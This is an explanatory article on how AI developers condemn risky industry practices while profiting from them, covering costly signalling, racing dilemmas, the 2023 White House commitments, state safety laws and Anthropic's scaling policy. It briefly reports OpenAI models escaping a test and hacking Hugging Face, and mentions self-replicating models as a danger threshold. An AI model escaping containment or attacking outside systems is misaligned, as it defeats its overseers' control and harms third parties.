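# AI developers and investors who condemn risky practices and still profit from them

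## What a disavowal can and cannot show

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the investors who finance them, often condemn practices in their own industry. Since 2023 their executives have criticised careless product releases, unsafe rivals, aggressive lobbying and extreme rhetoric about the technology. Meanwhile, several of these companies have gained customers, government contracts, favourable rules or share value from the conditions they criticise. Many of these disputes involve two rivals, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after leaving in late 2020, promising to put safety first. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with both. All five build frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable at the time.

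A disavowal is a public statement that condemns a practice or denies responsibility for it, such as "Rushed releases are dangerous." A commitment concerns the speaker's own future conduct, such as "We will release no model before an outside laboratory has tested it." An observer can later check whether the company kept that commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. Credibility therefore depends on what those actors believe, and they may be wrong.

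An apology accepts responsibility for something the speaker did, and it can appear alongside a disavowal. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to reports that departing staff risked their vested equity if they criticised the company. Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024) that Altman apologised, writing "This is on me", and disavowed the practice by adding that he had not known about it. A policy proposal differs from both because it asks a government to bind everybody. A company can propose a law against a practice and continue it until the law passes, so the useful check is what its lobbyists did about the law.

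Reputational distancing is a disavowal that protects the speaker's name without changing what the speaker does or gains. The term describes an effect, not a motive, so an executive's sincere statement can still qualify. Rosenstock (2023) makes this point about corporate ethics principles in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. Such principles can accurately reflect their writers' intentions and still be useless for predicting what the company will do.

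### Gaining from what one condemns

The most direct gain from a disavowal is a customer or a contract. OpenAI had begun to place advertisements in ChatGPT for users of its free and cheapest tiers, and in February 2026 Anthropic attacked the practice in a Super Bowl commercial, as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman called the campaign "deceptive" and said it misrepresented OpenAI's plans, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report. The commercial also promoted Claude, and its value to Anthropic depended on OpenAI continuing to sell advertisements, since Claude would not otherwise have differed from ChatGPT on that point. In March, Amodei in turn accused Altman of using Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to help OpenAI.

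Rules can also favour those who call for them. Suppose a company with a large safety department condemns careless developers and asks for mandatory testing and reporting. It already pays most of the cost of compliance, while a competitor with ten employees would have to start from nothing. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a law ends up serving the regulated companies instead of the public. The law may still be a good one, and the company may have asked for it for that reason.

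Ownership is the least visible of the three routes. An investor who condemns a reckless AI race but holds shares in the companies involved grows richer if the race continues. Founders and employees with equity are in the same position. A stock-market listing, which Anthropic and OpenAI both filed for confidentially in June 2026, puts a daily price on that equity. Even a warning that the technology is dangerously powerful can raise the price, because technology that powerful can presumably be sold.

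A company that profits from condemning risky practices may still be sincere. One that really is more careful than its rivals ought to attract customers who want care, so sincere and insincere companies would both profit from saying they are careful. Treating profit as proof of bad faith would also disqualify nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of the industry from criticising it. Public positions can also work against a company's interests. Amodei says Anthropic's position on chip policy made some of its own chip suppliers "very angry", as NDTV reported from a podcast interview in February 2026. Still, a gain offers a second explanation for a statement, so an observer who knows of the gain should rely less on the words and look for evidence that the gain would not explain.

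### Preferring restraint and still racing

Conduct is also harder to interpret than it looks. A company can condemn the race to build more powerful models and then join it without necessarily being a hypocrite, as a small example from game theory shows.

Two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down for safety work and racing ahead. The numbers stand for whatever the companies value, with A's payoff first.

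| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by one unit by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each they would have got by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei draws the comparison himself in a 2024 TIME profile, in a passage headed *Prisoner's dilemma*, where he complains that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones. According to Rosenstock's summary, Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that well-meaning developers face such a dilemma whenever responsible development costs anything extra.

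A company in this position can sincerely condemn the race and still take part in it. Whatever its values, it also has a reason to condemn its rival's haste. If A races, it gets 4 when B slows and 1 when B races; if A slows, it gets 3 when B slows and 0 when B races. A worried company and a cynical one would both like B to slow down, so a call for competitors to be careful is weak evidence about the company making it.

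Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 2 instead of 4. A regulator might fine the developer that races, its customers might leave, or its own leaders might fear an accident enough to value winning alone less.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by making the same choice as B. It gets 3 rather than 2 by slowing if B slows, and 1 rather than 0 by racing if B races. A's decision therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B slowing. Its expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so slowing is better when *p* exceeds one half. Inspections or shared test results that raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would reverse its decision without changing its values. Under the original payoffs, such assurance would make no difference, because the expected payoff from racing is one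 unit higher at every value of *p*.

Two companies may race for different reasons. One would cheat on any agreement if it could, while the other is waiting for a reason to trust its rival. An outsider can't tell them apart until somebody offers them a deal. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) builds this difference into a model of an AI race. Participants may promise to act safely, but the promise stands only when all parties agree to it. Those who promise and then take risks are punished by the partner they let down or by an outside institution. Those who refuse to promise may race without penalty, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe conduct. The distinction is useful for real companies because a firm that criticises the race but never promised to leave it has broken no promise. Anthropic's promise to pause in certain circumstances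 and the calls for a coordinated slowdown from companies still racing both depend on what rivals can be trusted to do.

The tables leave out a great deal. More than two companies build frontier models, they face the choice again with every new model, and nobody can read the payoffs off a balance sheet. The dilemma is also a convenient excuse for a company that would race anyway. One observable difference is that a company that wants to escape the first table has reason to support penalties and inspections that bind every company, including itself. This test has a weakness, since a company already in the lead may welcome rules that preserve its position.

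### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act or promise that an insincere speaker would find too burdensome to copy. The size of the burden matters less than how much it differs between sincere and insincere speakers. Michael Spence showed this in a 1973 model of the job market, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises. In the model, an employer who cannot observe ability offers a higher wage to applicants with more education. Able applicants then study and the others do not, provided that education is sufficiently harder for the less able. If education were equally easy for everyone, all applicants would get the diploma and the employer could not use it to judge their ability.

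*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. It was written mainly for policymakers who need to judge the intentions of governments and companies. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. It then describes four mechanisms, using a classification from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a study of signals between states. Quek sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the sender's later conduct can change them.

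| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Can later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Heavy investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

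Research on interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand, costs money from the start. A developer that remains careful can earn some of it back over time, for instance through more reliable products, but one that later abandons that approach will have wasted most of it.

Some evidence suggests that audiences respond to such signals. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that tied hands and sunk costs both shaped judgements of resolve. These studies concern international conflict, and they measure whether people believe a signal, not whether they are right to believe it.

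*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains how beliefs about an actor's intentions can differ from the truth. It is about how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies. Sunk costs fail as a signal when an aggressive actor gains at least as much from being believed as a restrained one, because it will accept the same costs, wait, and do as it likes later. By the same logic, a company that expects leadership in AI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat a well-funded safety laboratory as a minor expense, whatever its intentions. Tied hands work as a signal only if somebody is willing and able to punish a broken promise. If customers stay and regulators have no power to act, a company loses little by abandoning a public commitment.

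Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift problem". In standard models, an actor's character stays fixed, but organisations replace their people and people change their minds. A signal that was accurate when a company sent it may later mislead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures from OpenAI, among them the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and a former head of mission alignment. A promise from their time now depends on other people, though their leaving does not prove that the company's intentions changed.

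Rosenstock notes that an honest sender must also be able to bear the sacrifice a signal requires, and that signals requiring large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. A careful company may therefore not survive the acts that would prove most, so companies should not simply sacrifice more. Also, once customers or officials favour companies that publish a certain kind of safety document, companies will publish it for the reward, and the document loses some of its value as evidence of sincerity.

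### The delayed release of Claude

The best test of these ideas in *Decoding Intentions* is Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of roughly 50 people, had just finished training a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*. Releasing it could have brought the company fame and fortune, but Amodei decided against it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023.

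The CSET report praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause elsewhere. It classed the revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying its own release as an installment cost, and judged that the company meant to promote industry norms and did not plan to recover the money through a larger market share. It contrasted the delay with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a published report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Researchers had thought well of the card, but the report judged it a weaker signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. After that launch, competitors had hurried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews, and Google had created a fast-track "green lane" for new products. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, but people still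 learned something about the company from the launch, which illustrates the lesson in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that not all signals are intentional.

Amodei's own account is the strongest case for believing Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. According to NDTV, he told the podcast interviewer that Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race, that waiting was "very commercially expensive", and that the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Reuters estimated, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. A company interested only in growth would presumably have released the product.

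The cost of the delay is harder to establish than the delay itself, because the revenue Anthropic lost depends on what would have happened if it had released Claude earlier. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application ever, but it is not clear that anyone at Anthropic expected a chatbot to be worth that much, so the sacrifice may look larger in hindsight than it did in 2022. The label "installment cost" also fits only loosely. Anthropic could have ended the loss at any time by releasing Claude, and Quek observes that costs of this sort convince only when some further promise backs them. Anthropic may also have recovered part of the money. By the time investors valued it at $183 billion, Claude seemed to be the model businesses liked best, according to Fortune. If a reputation for caution helped win those businesses, the delay was closer to a reducible cost, and a company without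 scruples might have made the same investment, though it would have needed remarkable foresight to do so in 2022.

The delay also did not prevent the race. Amodei thinks the world probably gained a few months. But people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Altman then ordered a competing product as fast as possible. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. If this account is right, OpenAI believed Anthropic was about to race when Anthropic was in fact slowing down. Restraint cannot reassure a rival who doesn't see it, and in both tables above, a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

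The case study also caused a dispute inside OpenAI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was a director of strategy at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account syndicated in the Star-Advertiser, reports that Altman called her to say that the paper "could cause problems". The US Federal Trade Commission had begun to investigate OpenAI's handling of data. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, which Altman accepted. He later emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded her. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in the email, as quoted by Futurism. He had a point, because readers give more credit to criticism from someone who has reasons to keep quiet, which is the theory's central claim.

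Accounts differ on what came next. The Star-Advertiser reported, citing people with knowledge of the conversations, that Altman told other directors that board member Tasha McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said the description differed significantly from Altman's recollection. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, The New Yorker reported that Altman played directors off against one another to force Toner out. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed. Hetzner reported that she also said the board was already talking seriously about dismissing Altman when he did this, so the paper was at most one cause among several. The board voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November 2023. He was back within days, and Toner left the board.

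### Weighing words against acts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, quantifies the difference between a statement that requires no sacrifice and a signal that does. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 90% of 100 sincere companies and 80% of 100 insincere ones would publicly condemn careless releases. Of the 170 companies that make the statement, 90 are sincere, so hearing it should raise the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose that 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the insincere ones would perform some act, such as holding back a finished product at real expense. Of the 70 companies that act, 60 are sincere, so the probability rises from 50% to about 86%. In each case, the new odds of sincerity are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the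 two percentages, which is 9 to 8 for the statement and 6 to 1 for the act.

Holding a product back is weaker evidence of sincerity when insincere companies can profit from doing it. If it became good marketing, and 40% of insincere companies did it instead of 10%, the probability that a company holding a product back was sincere would be only 60%, even if sincere companies behaved no differently.

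If a company does not perform the act, the probability that it is sincere falls to about 31%, since 40 sincere companies and 90 insincere ones would also not have performed it. This is reason to doubt the company's sincerity but far from proof of insincerity, because four in ten sincere companies could not or would not bear the cost. Two reasonable people can also agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about its sincerity, because they started with different estimates. An observer who starts by thinking that one company in five is sincere would put the probability at about 22% after the statement and 60% after the act.

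Nobody has these percentages, but an outsider can collect the facts they would depend on by asking the same questions about each case.

1. What exactly did the speaker condemn? "Irresponsible AI" covers whatever the speaker is not doing, whereas "release without outside testing" is something an observer can catch the speaker doing.
2. What did the speaker gain, and would the gain survive if the practice stopped?
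3. What did the speaker pay, and would an insincere company have found the same payment worthwhile?
4. Can the speaker withdraw, and who would make it pay for doing so? When OpenAI paused in August 2026, Toner called it a positive sign, while Axios cautioned that nothing guaranteed that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before moving ahead.
5. Does the speaker's less public conduct agree with the statement? Lobbying records, contracts, political donations and disclosures to investors address audiences who want different things from a company than the public does.

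## The 2023 White House safety commitments

Outsiders can check a company's promises about its own conduct more easily than its criticism of others. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, meaning published promises that no law required them to make. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, which rivals later criticised over missing system cards, never signed.

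The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) starts from the principle that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. Every signatory therefore condemned careless releases and promised to avoid them. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models (attack them on purpose to find flaws) and to involve outside experts. They also agreed to share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. Finally, they promised to mark the origin of AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on significant new models, research societal risks such as bias, and develop AI systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

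Some of these promises are much easier to keep than others. A company that sells AI has good reason to work on cancer detection anyway, whereas outside testing can delay a launch. The text doesn't name an inspector, set a penalty or specify how much testing is enough. In the July version, the commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any released by then, so a company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4 could skip the tests without breaking its word.

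In return, the companies received immediate public credit. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI sent presidents to the White House event, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks*, and President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". The companies also gained some influence over later rules. They intended their promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which made the promises an obvious first draft of those regulations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected that they might become a framework for future government action, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A year later, Amazon vice-president Shannon Kellogg said they had "really served as a foundation" for work with policymakers, according to Transformer's *AI companies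 are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

That influence has a reasonable defence. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see a prototype before writing a law. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* listed an executive order and bipartisan legislation as the next steps. Biden signed the order in October 2023 and Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but the companies' promises stayed in place.

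### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept the eight commitments. They turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording and answered each question for all 16 companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, such as system cards, policies and blog posts, and stopped collecting it at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, for a total of 480 scores each. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

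One indicator comes from the commitment on model weights, which calls for a "robust insider threat detection program". To score 1, a company had to show publicly that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Nvidia sells threat detection to clients, but it scored 0 because Wang and colleagues found no clear statement that it uses the technology internally. OpenAI also scored 0 because they found no evidence either way.

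The companies averaged 53% across all the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
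| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, and the average score was 17%. Both figures count Palantir as a zero. The detailed score table gives Palantir full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, which raises the average to 23%. The overall average also depends on how many points each commitment is worth. Public reporting is worth seven points, while rewards for outside reports are worth only two. If every commitment counted equally, the overall average would be 49%.

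A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is easiest to defend for model weights, since a detailed account of how a company protects them could help a thief. Stability AI, one of the eleven, releases its weights openly and so has less to protect. The 17% is therefore poor evidence of how well companies guard their models, though it shows how little an outsider can verify. Wang and colleagues point out that each indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

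The scores can also overstate what a company has done, because one public sign of action was enough to earn credit. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, largely because of the system card for its o1 model. The method excluded press reports, such as the Washington Post's account that OpenAI had rushed another model, GPT-4o, through internal testing in a week. According to Transformer, a whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had arranged the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI also got credit for a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws in its models, although Transformer had reported that the scheme excluded such flaws. Palantir got half of its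 14 points by default because it did not make the relevant kinds of model.

Early signatories scored higher than late ones, but the reason is hard to determine. Apple had about five months between signing and the cut-off date. The September group had more than 15 months, which should have been enough to publish a few documents, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Inflection signed in July 2023 with the leaders but scored 37%, below the September average, which supports their explanation. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the commitments. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership counted towards two indicators, but those can explain only about seven of the 33 percentage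 points between the groups.

The scores also can't establish what the commitments changed. Companies earned the same points for existing practices as for new ones, and OpenAI had published its GPT-4 system card four months before signing. Signing was itself a very weak signal of a company's conduct, since companies scoring anywhere from 13% to 83% all signed. Some of the conduct behind the scores is better evidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models for risk assessments. A careless company would have had more to fear from those tests, although the arrangement presumably also earned both companies goodwill in Washington.

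### A precedent from the chemical industry

The chemical industry had tried self-regulation long before. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% to 14%, after several disasters, including the leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to follow. It contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions target. A board member called the arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

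King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members had become cleaner. It used a public register of the toxic emissions that US factories must report by law. Researchers on AI companies have no such register. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, then scored each facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

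Responsible Care members were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. They improved no faster after joining. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the acceleration after 1990 came mostly from firms outside the programme.

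An example with invented figures shows why a code without penalties appeals to poor performers. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a dirty firm, which badly needs the good name, and 2 to a clean one. Following the code costs the dirty firm 6 and the clean firm 1. If somebody enforces the code, the clean firm gains 1 by joining and the dirty firm loses 1, so only the clean firm joins. If nobody enforces it, the dirty firm can join, ignore the code and keep the full 5. Economists call this adverse selection, because the worst firms have the most to gain from joining, and moral hazard, because members can join without making any effort to comply. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists both among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding on other firms' efforts. The chemical data only partly fit this account. Dirty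 firms were over-represented from the beginning, but King and Lenox saw no sign of others rushing to join later.

The White House commitments more closely resemble moral hazard, because the signatories of 2023 faced no more inspection than the chemical firms had. Adverse selection again fits less well, since the first companies to sign generally scored best. But a large company can produce safety documents at little cost, and nobody has a register of careless AI releases to compare them with.

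In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

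### Promises that the law now enforces

California was the first US state to make companies' safety promises legally enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

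The clause in California's SB 53 on developers' published frameworks is the most useful for telling a commitment from a gesture. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a prohibited false statement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying principle, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. One of that report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

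This arrangement binds a company, but the company decides how strictly. The state can enforce a promise of outside testing before every release, so a vague framework is much safer to publish. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and for a company at that threshold the penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late changes narrowed which employees the law protects. John Bailey defends the general approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*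 (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 covers only part of what companies promised in 2023. It requires developers to publish reports and explain how they secure unreleased model weights, the commitment on which companies had scored worst. It does not require them to mark AI-generated images or reward outside researchers. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

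New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the act's deadlines and fines. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require third-party audits (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*), which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

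| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Civil penalties |

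Audits would fix the main weakness in Wang and colleagues' scores, because an auditor can examine what a company does as well as what it publishes.

The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some false safety claims under a much older law that prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one untested, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deception even though no law required the tests. It would have a harder case against "We take safety seriously", which is too vague to disprove, or against a promise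 that only officials read.

The FTC used this power against Facebook over broken privacy promises. The company accepted an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A first deception case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and the large fines come if the company breaks that order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas do not mean the FTC has found that either company broke the law. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design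 of its models. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

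## Anthropic's promise to pause, and promises that depend on rivals

California can now fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so what a developer can be fined for depends on how firmly it words the framework. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy went further than the White House commitments of that summer because it promised that Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its ability to build more powerful models ran ahead of its ability to make them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that this was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, but it dropped the promise in February 2026.

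### How the pause would have worked

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on US biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

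Tests can't find the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous, so Anthropic built in a margin. It promised to test a model every time its effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better techniques) grew fourfold. It also meant to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test could therefore grow to almost four times the threshold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

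If a test gave a warning before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and continue. If the model really was close to the next level, training would remain paused until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

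Anthropic's promise to pause hardly depended on what its rivals did. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

That changed with the second version, in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces a much broader escape clause to this version. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version with the pause promise, the clause is in footnote 17. Under it, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about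 to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops training or release | A warning that a model is near the next level before its safeguards are ready | A model that needs safeguards Anthropic lacks, unless interim measures give equal assurance | Two situations that depend on rivals, described below |
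| Who decides | The policy prescribes the response, and the board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board | The same two, but the board must approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | None, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks them | Anthropic promises the strictest safeguards only if rivals have them or it is clearly ahead |
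| Safeguards for much more powerful models | Promised, but mostly undefined | Promised, but mostly undefined | Recommended to the whole industry |

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic has reversed its approach. It used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not follow. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

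### What replaced it

Anthropic published version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved security strong enough to resist thieves working for a foreign state to the second list. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and promised a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

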